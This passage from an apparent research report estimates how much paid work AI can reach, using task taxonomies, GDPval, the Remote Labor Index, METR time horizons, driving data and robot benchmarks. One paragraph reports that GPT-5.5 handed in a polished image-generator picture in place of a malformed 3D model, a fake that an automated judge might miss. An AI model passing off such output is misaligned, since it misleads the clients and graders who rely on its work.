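Digital work at C2 or below accounts for 1.5% + 15.3% + 27.9% = 44.7% of all labour time. Digital work at every cognitive level accounts for 48.9%. So if AI meets the pass standard on everything at C2 or below that needs no physical ability, its coverage is:

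- 44.7% of all paid work
- 44.7 ÷ 48.9 = 91% of digital paid work

Both figures are for the same AI doing the same work. An assessment that starts with a list of computer tasks, as OpenAI's GDPval test does, will produce the second kind of figure.

Better digital AI can't raise coverage of all paid work by much. Adding C3 and C4 would bring it to only 48.9%, even though coverage of digital work would reach 100%. This limit matters more now than in March 2026, when Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga thought it debatable whether expert work was within AI's reach. Almost all further growth in coverage has to come from physical work, or from redesigning jobs to include less of it.

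The next table adds the physical levels one at a time. The "all work" column sums cells of the labour-time table. The column after it is Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's own calculation, which leaves out work restricted by professional standards, laws or the need for a human agent (R2 and above).

| Work included | All work | Without R2 and above | Their date |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 and C1, digital only | 16.8% | 16.2% | Now |
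| C0 to C2, digital only | 44.7% | 40.2% | About 1 year |
| Adding D1 | 58.3% | 50.5% | About 2 years |
| Adding D2 | 74.3% | 65.3% | 3 to 5 years |

Rules take only 4.5 percentage points off the digital figure, whereas physical requirements take 49 points off the 93.7%. Changing licensing laws would therefore open up much less work to AI than good robot hands would, at least if the models graded the rules correctly. Their grades for rules are probably their least reliable, since 80% of the disputes left after the second round were about the regulatory scale.

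### Half the time is still left for the worker

AI passes a task here if it at least halves the time a worker spends on it, so these percentages are not the share of work that AI can take over. If AI exactly halved the time for every task in the 44.7%, it would free about 22% of all paid hours, and people would still work on every one of those tasks.

A stricter standard, such as finishing the task alone to a professional's satisfaction, would probably give lower coverage. The taxonomy can't show how much lower, because no AI attempted any of the 23,850 units. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga decided which cognitive level AI had reached, partly from test results in mathematics and software, and then counted every task at or below that level as covered. Some C2 tasks are surely harder for AI than others, perhaps because they depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down.

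Actual use is also well below what the scales suggest. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga quote research by Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to that research, AI could in theory help with 94% of computing and mathematical tasks, but people's use of Claude covered only 33%. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga grade 84% of the work in those occupations as digital and at C2 or below. Neither physical difficulty nor regulation explains much of the gap between 84% and 33%. The time it takes to change how people work may explain more of it, and so may the use of other companies' models, which Anthropic's data would not include.

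### What the 2023 exposure score measured

The rule about halving a worker's time comes from Eloundou and colleagues, whose study became the main source for later claims about AI and jobs. They labelled O*NET tasks in three groups:

- E0: a language model can't halve the time without loss of quality
- E1: a language model can do so on its own
- E2: it could do so with extra software built around it

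Their raters had to imagine a model that handled only text, and no more than 2,000 words of it at once. People and GPT-4 both did the rating. In total, about 15% of tasks were E1, and adding E2 brought the share to between 47% and 56%. The best-known result is that 80% of American workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed. (This figure counts E2 tasks at half weight.)

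Physical work got the lowest scores. Thirty-four occupations scored zero on every measure, including dishwashers, stonemasons, slaughterers and professional athletes. Barbers scored as fairly exposed, which Eloundou and colleagues call a curious result of not weighting tasks by importance. Without weighting, cutting hair counts no more than tasks like keeping records.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried to reproduce GPT-4's 2023 E0 labels from their own three scales. Of the cut-offs they tried, the best uses only the physical scale and counts a task as unexposed if it is D1 or higher. This rule matches the 2023 label 81% of the time, while calling every task exposed would match it about 56% of the time. The rule covers more than physical contact, because D1 includes tasks that only involve looking or moving around.

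The 2023 score therefore largely measured whether a task could be done at a desk. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, provide separate evidence for this. They rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and gets a score for each attempt. Any task that needs a body gets a rating of zero. Across occupations, their index has a correlation of 0.91 with the main GPT-4-rated version of the 2023 score. When they remove the physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38. With the human-rated version, it falls from 0.85 to slightly below zero.

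Both indices give low scores to manual jobs such as laying concrete, but their scores for office jobs differ much more. Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the 2023 score mostly measures how cognitive a job is. An economist who finds that "exposed" occupations are changing may therefore have found only that desk jobs are changing, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

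### Can language models do the grading?

Much of the research in the National Center for O*NET Development's *AI Impact Review* uses the same database, and language models increasingly rate the tasks. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 instructions to three newer models. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives the example of accountants, whom Claude 4.5 rates as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rates much lower.

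The physical scale should be less vulnerable to this problem. Under the 2023 instructions, a model judges what AI can do, which changes with each generation of AI, whereas whether a task involves touching things stays the same. Tomei and Klein Teeselink's three models agreed on a yes-or-no question about physical work for 94% to 95% of tasks. The researchers found that 43.9% of tasks need a body. That is between Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's 51.1% for everything above D0 and 36.3% for everything above D1, although the 43.9% is a share of tasks and the other two figures are shares of hours. The rough size of the digital half therefore looks fairly reliable.

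The finer grades are less secure. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga ran their whole procedure three times on 420 tasks and compared the results:

| Scale | Agreement between runs before the second round | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| Physical | 79.5% | 88.6% |
| Regulatory | 71.1% | 98.3% |

About one physical grade in nine changes from one run to the next, even after the models have been shown each other's reasoning. Models trained on much the same text can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a grade is correct. When Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried larger models from the same three companies, those models graded more tasks at D3 or above. The researchers kept the smaller models' grades, arguing that the larger models were grading tasks by what today's robots can do instead of what the task requires. That may be right, but the split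 between D2 and D3 depends partly on which models' grades are used.

Work that combines cognitive and physical tasks is the hardest to grade. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in Yin and colleagues' study disagreed most about such jobs and about supervisors. Splitting tasks into units should help, but it doesn't always separate cognitive from physical work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give a heating engineer's diagnosis a D0 and a chiropractor's a D3, even though both examples already separate the diagnosis from the hands-on work. If the chiropractor's diagnosis counts as physical because it follows an examination, the engineer's should count as physical too.

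O*NET is also out of date in places. It still lists developing film as a task for photographers, which counts as D2, and taking documents to the courthouse as a task for paralegals, which counts as D3, although many courts now require electronic filing. Such errors make work look more physical than it is, so the true digital share may be somewhat above 48.9%.

### Dates, and the problem of driving

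Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga give three different figures for how much work AI can reach now. Their table of dates lists 16.2% of labour time as "now" and 40.2% as about a year away, but their abstract describes the same 40.2% as within current reach. A chart draws the 2026 boundary around 50.5%, and Parshall, posting on the forum LessWrong as dan.parshall, announced that AI could reach "over half of task-time" today.

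The middle figure is the easiest to defend at the end of 2026, because it counts only work that needs no equipment beyond a computer. The 50.5% figure counts all of D1 because cameras are cheap and mobile robots already work in warehouses, but a robot that can cross a warehouse can't necessarily patrol a school. Generalizing from one task is a bigger problem at D2, which fills 16.2% of American labour time. Part of the evidence there is a humanoid robot that succeeds 98% of the time at simple picking and placing for Amazon. The OECD is stricter, since success at a single task, such as driving, doesn't raise its rating for a whole field.

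Driving is also hard to place on the scale. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga put it in D3 and call driverless taxis the one dominant commercial success at that level. But the boundary test for D3 is whether the worker could pause for five seconds without consequence, and a driver who does that on a motorway may well kill someone. By that test, most driving belongs in D4. There is also a case for D1, because a driver moves through the world while avoiding contact with anything in it.

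D4 contains only 0.6% of labour time, so moving the country's paid driving into it would make it noticeably larger. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga say that D4 has no commercial deployments and won't reach commercial scale until 2040 or later. If driving is D4, that is already wrong, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers. Machines would then be commercially successful at one task on the top level while still performing poorly at much of the level below, such as tidying a living room.

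The levels still describe reasonably well what different jobs require, but they aren't a reliable guide to the order in which machines will learn to do those jobs. Machines can learn a narrow task earlier than its level suggests if it has a huge market, years of recorded data and tens of billions of dollars behind it. For the same reason, the dates for D3, which run from 2029 for a few valuable tasks to 2038 for most of the level, should have wide error bars.

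### Work that nobody pays for

O*NET is a list of occupations, so it leaves out unpaid work such as a parent cooking dinner, even though it covers the same task when a restaurant cook does it. Eloundou and colleagues note that the government's employment data also mostly leave out self-employed, undocumented and informal workers, who include many house cleaners, nannies and handymen. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga take their employment weights from the agency that produces those data. There are gaps in digital work as well. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no separate category for the data workers who help build AI systems.

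Unpaid work is a much larger omission. In the American Time Use Survey, a government study in which people account for everything they did on one day, those aged 15 and over spend roughly two hours a day on housework, cooking, repairs and gardening. They spend about another half an hour looking after members of their household. Paid work takes around three and a half hours. (These averages include weekends, students and retired people, which is why the last figure looks so low.)

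That is about 0.7 hours of unpaid work for every paid hour. Suppose all of it is physical. Adding it to the task set would then change the earlier figures as follows:

| | Paid work only | Paid and unpaid work |
|---|---|---|
| Digital share of labour time | 48.9% | 48.9 ÷ 1.71 = 29% |
| Digital work at C2 or below | 44.7% | 44.7 ÷ 1.71 = 26% |

Some household work is digital, such as paying bills or booking a dentist appointment, so the real drop would be slightly smaller. However, the survey's half-hour figure includes care only when it is the main activity, so a parent who makes soup while keeping a toddler away from the stove is recorded as cooking.

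Most housework would probably be D3, because homes vary and are full of soft, fragile and badly placed objects. Some care is harder. Bathing a baby, for example, fails the five-second test, which puts it in a level that contains almost no paid work.

Leaving out unpaid work makes sense for predicting wages. It makes less sense in a claim about most of the tasks people do, and it can make physical work seem to disappear. One of the two economists repaired the plumbing at home with Claude's help, after showing it photographs of the problem, instead of calling a plumber. The paper gives this as an example of AI reducing the physical difficulty of a task. But the economist still had to do the repair by hand, and that time isn't counted because the work was no longer done by a paid plumber.

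## GDPval: an economic test limited to computer work

OpenAI's GDPval test gives AI models real assignments from 44 occupations, and professionals compare the results with an experienced colleague's work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, by contrast, graded tasks without having any AI attempt them. GDPval's task set is far smaller than O*NET's and contains no physical work.

### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

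*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024. They range from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%) and together make up about 76% of GDP. The 5% cut-off already excludes a lot of physical work, because construction, transport and warehousing, farming, and hotels and restaurants all fall below it.

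GDPval then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. From each sector, it took the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total wages (number of workers times average pay). Lower-paid occupations with many workers, such as counter and rental clerks, can therefore qualify alongside lawyers. Eight of the nine sectors supplied five occupations each, and retail supplied four, presumably because no fifth retail occupation counted as digital.

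To decide which occupations were digital, they had GPT-4o label each O*NET task as digital or not. They weighted each task by its O*NET ratings, dividing each rating by its maximum:

weight = (frequency ÷ 7 + importance ÷ 5 + relevance ÷ 100) ÷ 3

An occupation is predominantly digital if its digital tasks have at least 60% of the total weight.

These weights don't measure working time. O*NET's frequency scale runs from 1 for a task done once a year or less to 7 for one done at least hourly. If two tasks both score 4 for importance and 90 for relevance, the hourly task gets a weight of 0.90 and the yearly one 0.61. The hourly task therefore counts only about 1.5 times as much, though it may take hundreds of times as many hours. As a result, an occupation can pass the 60% rule even if its workers spend most of the day away from a computer.

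Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet, drawing or other file that the professional produced. OpenAI's models screened the submissions and flagged any task not done mainly on a computer. The selection therefore filters out physical work first by occupation and then by task.

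### Blind comparisons and their results

To grade a model, a professional from the task's occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. This takes over an hour on average. The published scores come from a "gold" subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. In the original study, each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

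The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. If two equally good professionals tied in a share *t* of comparisons, each would win or tie (1 + *t*) ÷ 2 of them, or 55% if *t* were 10%. A score slightly above 50% therefore means the model is about as good as the experts.

A model's work can lose a comparison and still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic (3% as catastrophic). In another 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version. They considered the rest, roughly half, acceptable but weaker than the human's work. The scores would be considerably higher if the standard were "usable" instead of "as good as an expert's".

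In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 in 2026, it reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a stronger model, lists other tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads a separate ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, with an Elo rating of 1866. Elo ratings, also used in chess, show how models compare with one another and can't be converted into a win rate against professionals.

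### What the test includes of a nurse's job

Registered nurses are among the five health care occupations, so they passed the 60% rule, although most people would call nursing a hands-on job. A nursing professional who worked on the project praised the tasks for requiring "careful attention to clinical accuracy and professional formatting", which describes a nurse's paperwork more than physical care.

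The test's rules determine which nursing duties it can represent:

| Duty | Can GDPval include it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a report from supplied notes | Yes | The result is a file |
| Drafting a care plan from a written case | Yes | The result is a file |
| Measuring blood pressure | No | It requires contact with the patient |
| Giving an injection and watching for a reaction | No | It requires handling, observation and quick action |
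| Reassuring a relative by phone | No | The test excludes communication between people |
| Updating a real patient's record in the hospital's software | No | The test excludes private data and proprietary software |

The last two duties are digital, so the test also leaves out some work that nurses could do at a computer. The reports it can include may depend on readings that a nurse took by hand.

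### What the $3 trillion measures

Patwardhan and colleagues report that people in the 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. This includes all $323 billion that nurses earn, for bedside care as well as paperwork. Because the total covers whole occupations and not just the tasks the test takes from them, multiplying it by 84.9% does not show that AI can do $2.5 trillion worth of work.

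Suppose an occupation barely meets the 60% rule, and AI matches experts on 85% of its digital tasks. By GDPval's weights, AI then covers 0.6 × 85% = 51% of the occupation. This estimate assumes that the sampled tasks represent all the digital ones, but the gold subset includes only 208 of the occupations' 1,470 O*NET tasks (14%). According to the paper's abstract, GDPval covers the majority of "work activities", which are 41 very broad categories. The gold subset includes 26 of them.

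The score isn't weighted by total wages either. Nurses and concierges each account for 2.3% of it because each occupation has five gold tasks, although concierges earn only $1.8 billion in total. Weighting by total wages would raise the nurses' share to about 11%.

A win also doesn't save the whole cost of the work, because someone has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when the result isn't good enough:

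expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

Here *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, GDPval uses *w* = 0.39, with 404 minutes for the expert's work and 109 for the review. The model itself takes about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, so a model 90 times faster than the expert speeds up the work by only 12%. If *w* rose to 0.85 and nothing else changed, the work would go about 2.3 times as fast as without AI.

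Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval an initial cut of knowledge work, and say that it excludes manual work and tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge. They also say that their requests supply the full context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. When they cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI that does better on such tests to be more useful in practice. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to show that AI can do a digital job from start to finish.

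### Whole projects from a freelance website

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on complete freelance projects, such as building a web game or animating an advertisement. They began with the 64 categories of work on the freelancing website Upwork and removed unsuitable ones. They then bought past work from freelancers in the remaining categories and added some projects from elsewhere. After checking the material, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

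They excluded physical work, such as local photography, and projects that require teamwork or contact with the client. They also excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that graders couldn't view in a web browser.

Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes sense in a test designed to track progress, since easy projects are of little use for measuring it. But it lowers the "automation rate", the share of projects on which AI does at least as well as the freelancer. If writing made up a tenth of the test and AI passed all of it, the first result would rise from 2.5% to about 12%.

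Three graders compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement between graders, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project fails. Two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every pass, and in a random sample of 50 projects they found none that graders had wrongly failed.

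The best system in the first round was Manus, an AI agent that passed 2.5% of projects. Some failures were obvious, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best result, passing 15.8% of projects (about 38 of the 240), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The increase reflects both better models and the Center for AI Safety's improvements to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The center gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. It also raised the spending limit from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Newer models have come out since July, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do now.

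The two tests give very different results for the same model:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One assignment from a job | A whole freelance project |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours (gold subset) | 11.5 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, graphics, audio |
| Score | Share of comparisons won or tied | Share of projects done at least as well as by the freelancer |
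| First best result (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Neither test includes physical work, so GPT-5.5's scores of 85% and 6% show how much the choice of tasks matters even within digital work. The harnesses and grading methods also differ, but both tests compare AI with a paid professional's work. The kind of output probably explains much of the gap. A language model can write a report directly, but to make a product video it has to operate several programs and notice when the picture looks wrong.

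When GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom, it submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An automated judge may miss such a fake if it can't use the design software properly. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human graders with an AI judge, which estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human graders' figure.

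Neither score is a good estimate for all digital work. GDPval over-represents the documents that language models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index leaves out most writing, and both omit conversations with clients and colleagues. A fair estimate would need a sample of everything people do at computers, weighted by the hours they spend on it.

Project length explains less of the gap than one might expect. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people under two hours, and METR also finds that models do worse on longer software tasks. But on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. The newest models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, yet they finished in minutes some coding and digital art work that would have taken a person hours.

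## Time horizons: comparing software, computer use and driving on one scale

Project length made little difference on the Remote Labor Index, but on METR's software tasks, task length predicts failure well. METR used this relationship to define an AI's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. Since people can be timed writing code, driving or washing dishes, one scale could in principle cover both digital and physical tasks.

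### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If it can't get a reliable time this way, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyze METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured time. The AI then attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

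METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A more capable AI has a higher α. The slope β is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon h is the time at which log₂ h = α ÷ β. The curve can then be rewritten as:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β log₂(t/h)))

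For example, take an AI with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's original tasks.

| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The same curve gives a horizon of 12 minutes at 80% reliability and 18 seconds at 99%, but the 99% figure is only calculated from the curve, not measured. One of the method's main authors estimates in a post for METR that measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths.

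The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. The AI usually finishes several times faster. Its even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The software scale becomes unreliable above 16 hours

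METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of 4 minutes. METR estimates 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to give the curve a clear upper bound. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, and stronger models have come out since.

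Long tasks are also expensive to time, and METR (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) also found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The pace of progress is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in human times, as large as the spread between people, would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

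METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where the work requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

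Horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those taking four to eight. That implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites estimates that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks.

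### Nine benchmarks from other fields

In July 2025, METR applied the measure outside its own task set in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, using published scores on nine benchmarks and its own estimates of how long the tasks take people. Many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage for each model, which isn't enough to work out both α and β. In those cases, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would reproduce the model's score.

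Some of the human times were very rough estimates. For one set of programming problems, they were based on how long a METR researcher had taken to solve similar problems while practising for job interviews.

Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model works from an image of the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driving system doubled only about every 20 months. At that pace it would grow eightfold in five years, whereas a horizon that doubles every seven months would grow about 380-fold.

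The choice of field can produce absurd time horizons. Epoch AI, a research group, cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, although Moravec recalled that a person still had to type in the moves at that time.

METR gives no time horizon for robot manipulation in its text. In the appendix, METR includes RLBench, a benchmark for a simulated robot arm, and explains that it would use the length of the demonstrations for the benchmark's 18 tasks as the human time. But METR never mentions RLBench when discussing the results, so driving is the only physical skill in the comparison.

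### A different method for driving

Tesla's system drives while a person supervises. METR calculated the system's time horizon from the average distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving and the person takes over. The data came from a website that combines drivers' survey answers with records from two tracking apps. METR converted miles into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, weighted both equally, and multiplied the result by the natural logarithm of 2.

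The last step assumes a constant failure rate. If the mean time between failures is m, the chance of driving for time t without a failure is e^(−t/m). This equals 50% when t = m × ln 2, or about 0.69m. At 30 mph, a car that averages 40 city miles between disengagements averages 80 minutes between them, so its 50% horizon is about 55 minutes.

The result is in minutes, like a software horizon, but it implies a different curve of success rate against task length. Under a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, it is about 1/200. If a car and a coding agent had the same 50% horizon, the car would therefore be more reliable on short tasks.

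A more basic problem is that a long drive mostly repeats the same short task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could each solve one. The miles of a drive have to be driven in order, but a new driver could take over at almost any point without knowing what happened before, which is rarely true of a difficult piece of software. The driving figure therefore measures endurance more than task difficulty.

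The data are also weak. Drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look better than it is. They may also take over out of caution when nothing has gone wrong. METR thought that Waymo, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but couldn't get the data it needed. The 20-month doubling time describes one company's product as its customers used it. It is weak evidence of how fast machines in general are learning to drive, and even weaker evidence of their progress in other physical skills.

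### What catching up in computer use would mean

OSWorld tests whether AI can do short jobs in ordinary computer programs. People succeed at about 72% of them, and the median job takes a person 112 seconds. In spring 2025, the best AI system scored 42.5%.

OSWorld examined 550 failures from its own early experiments and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The models often planned the right steps and then missed the button, which looks like a small case of Moravec's paradox within a digital task. But inaccurate clicking may not fully explain the short time horizons on computer use, because models also had short horizons on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

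The 42.5% is long out of date. Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025, well beyond the human result. But even an AI that beats people on OSWorld may still have a short time horizon. Suppose every job takes the median time. METR divides OSWorld times by 0.7236 to allow for the jobs that people fail, which turns 112 seconds into 155. With a slope of 0.6, the implied horizons are:

| Score on OSWorld | Implied 50% horizon |
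|---|---|
| 42.5% (best AI, spring 2025) | 1.8 minutes |
| 72% (people) | 8 minutes |
| 85% | 19 minutes |
| 95% | 77 minutes |

An AI would need to score about 95% on two-minute jobs just to reach the range of time horizons that models had on software tasks in 2025. That score would also be weak evidence of how well it would do on hour-long jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, where the work is longer and often involves several programs, even the best model failed most projects.

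On the other hand, the original gap may have been smaller than "40 to 100 times" suggests. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer software tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer use has a similar flat stretch, models could cross much of the gap with a modest improvement.

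Poor perception can improve, as it does when a model learns to click accurately, and that is mildly encouraging for robotics. But a mouse pointer goes exactly where the software sends it, while a robot's gripper can slip. A developer can also reset the same screen thousands of times for practice, whereas someone may have to clean up after a robot's mistake before it can try again. METR had data on too few fields with short time horizons to know whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

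### Does human time measure physical difficulty?

A robot can fail to pick up a can, which takes a person about a second, but might easily push a cart down an empty corridor, which might take a person five minutes. On a set of tasks like these, the slope β could be close to zero or even have the wrong sign. If Moravec was right about evolution, we should expect this, because even a brief human movement can rely on very old abilities.

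When the slope β is small, a modest change in success rate produces a large change in the horizon. Suppose an AI's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from 50% to 60%. If β is 0.6, its horizon grows 1.6-fold, but if β is 0.1, it grows about 17-fold. METR therefore leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25.

Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores would give the model a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that longer videos add footage without requiring more steps of reasoning. A longer physical task may likewise involve more walking or wiping without any harder movements.

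Some robot results support this suspicion, though they measure task length in robot steps rather than human seconds. In *Foresight* (2026), one policy controlled the same robot arm for about 1,150 steps per attempt on each of three tasks. It succeeded in 8% of attempts at a precise Lego task and 50% of attempts at arranging objects. In *DexSuite* (2026), success dropped sharply on tasks that involve handling several objects in turn. But one policy succeeded in 89% of attempts at moving a pan, which has a limit of 500 steps, close to the 600 allowed for stacking.

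The number of subgoals a robot must complete in a row may be a better predictor. *LADDER* (2026) tests robots in simulation on tasks with one to ten subgoals. A policy without a planner succeeded 85.4% of the time with one subgoal, 26.9% with two and never with five. If the subgoals were independent and equally hard, it would have succeeded 73% of the time with two (0.854²). Finishing the first subgoal may leave the robot in a position from which it can't start the second, or the longer tasks may be harder in other ways.

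METR's curve drawn through the first two results, with subgoals in place of minutes, has a slope of 2.8 and a 50% horizon of about 1.6 subgoals. The slope is more than four times as steep as for METR's software tasks. The best system in *LADDER*, which uses ready-made movements, succeeded at 62.0% of all tasks, so these figures aren't a fixed limit for robots.

The METR post on the method's limits includes an estimate for robots in human time, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a "real-world coffee-making time horizon" of only about 2 minutes. The figure is better read as an illustration than as a result, because the post doesn't explain how it was measured and a single chore varies little in length, which makes it hard to fit a curve.

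Mean time between failures doesn't require a link between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is, so it suits continuous work such as driving or sorting parcels. The robot benchmark CALVIN uses a similar measure for separate chores. It gives the robot a chain of instructions and counts how many the robot completes in order before its first error, according to *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025).

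Neither measure includes a human baseline. An assessor would also have to measure how long a person goes between mistakes, ideally both when working by hand and when teleoperating the same robot. The definition of failure also matters, because a dropped sock and a dropped glass would each count once. Mean time between failures also makes slower robots look more reliable. According to Epoch AI, robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so a robot that breaks as many plates per hundred as a person would go 3 to 10 times longer between breakages. Counting failures per plate would be fairer for washing up.

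## Useful chores and athletic records: two pictures of robots in 2026

In a February 2026 review of 14 physical tasks, Epoch AI estimated that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. That August, a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Both results are accurate, but the tasks were very different. The review covers work that somebody might pay a robot to do, such as unloading boxes or folding shirts, whereas most of the Beijing events were sports.

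### How Epoch AI chose and rated its tasks

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assess five industrial tasks, six household tasks and three navigation tasks. They looked for economically important tasks that use skills helpful for other work. They also needed enough demonstrations or deployments to judge each task. This requirement probably favours robots a little, because it excludes work that no robot has come close to doing.

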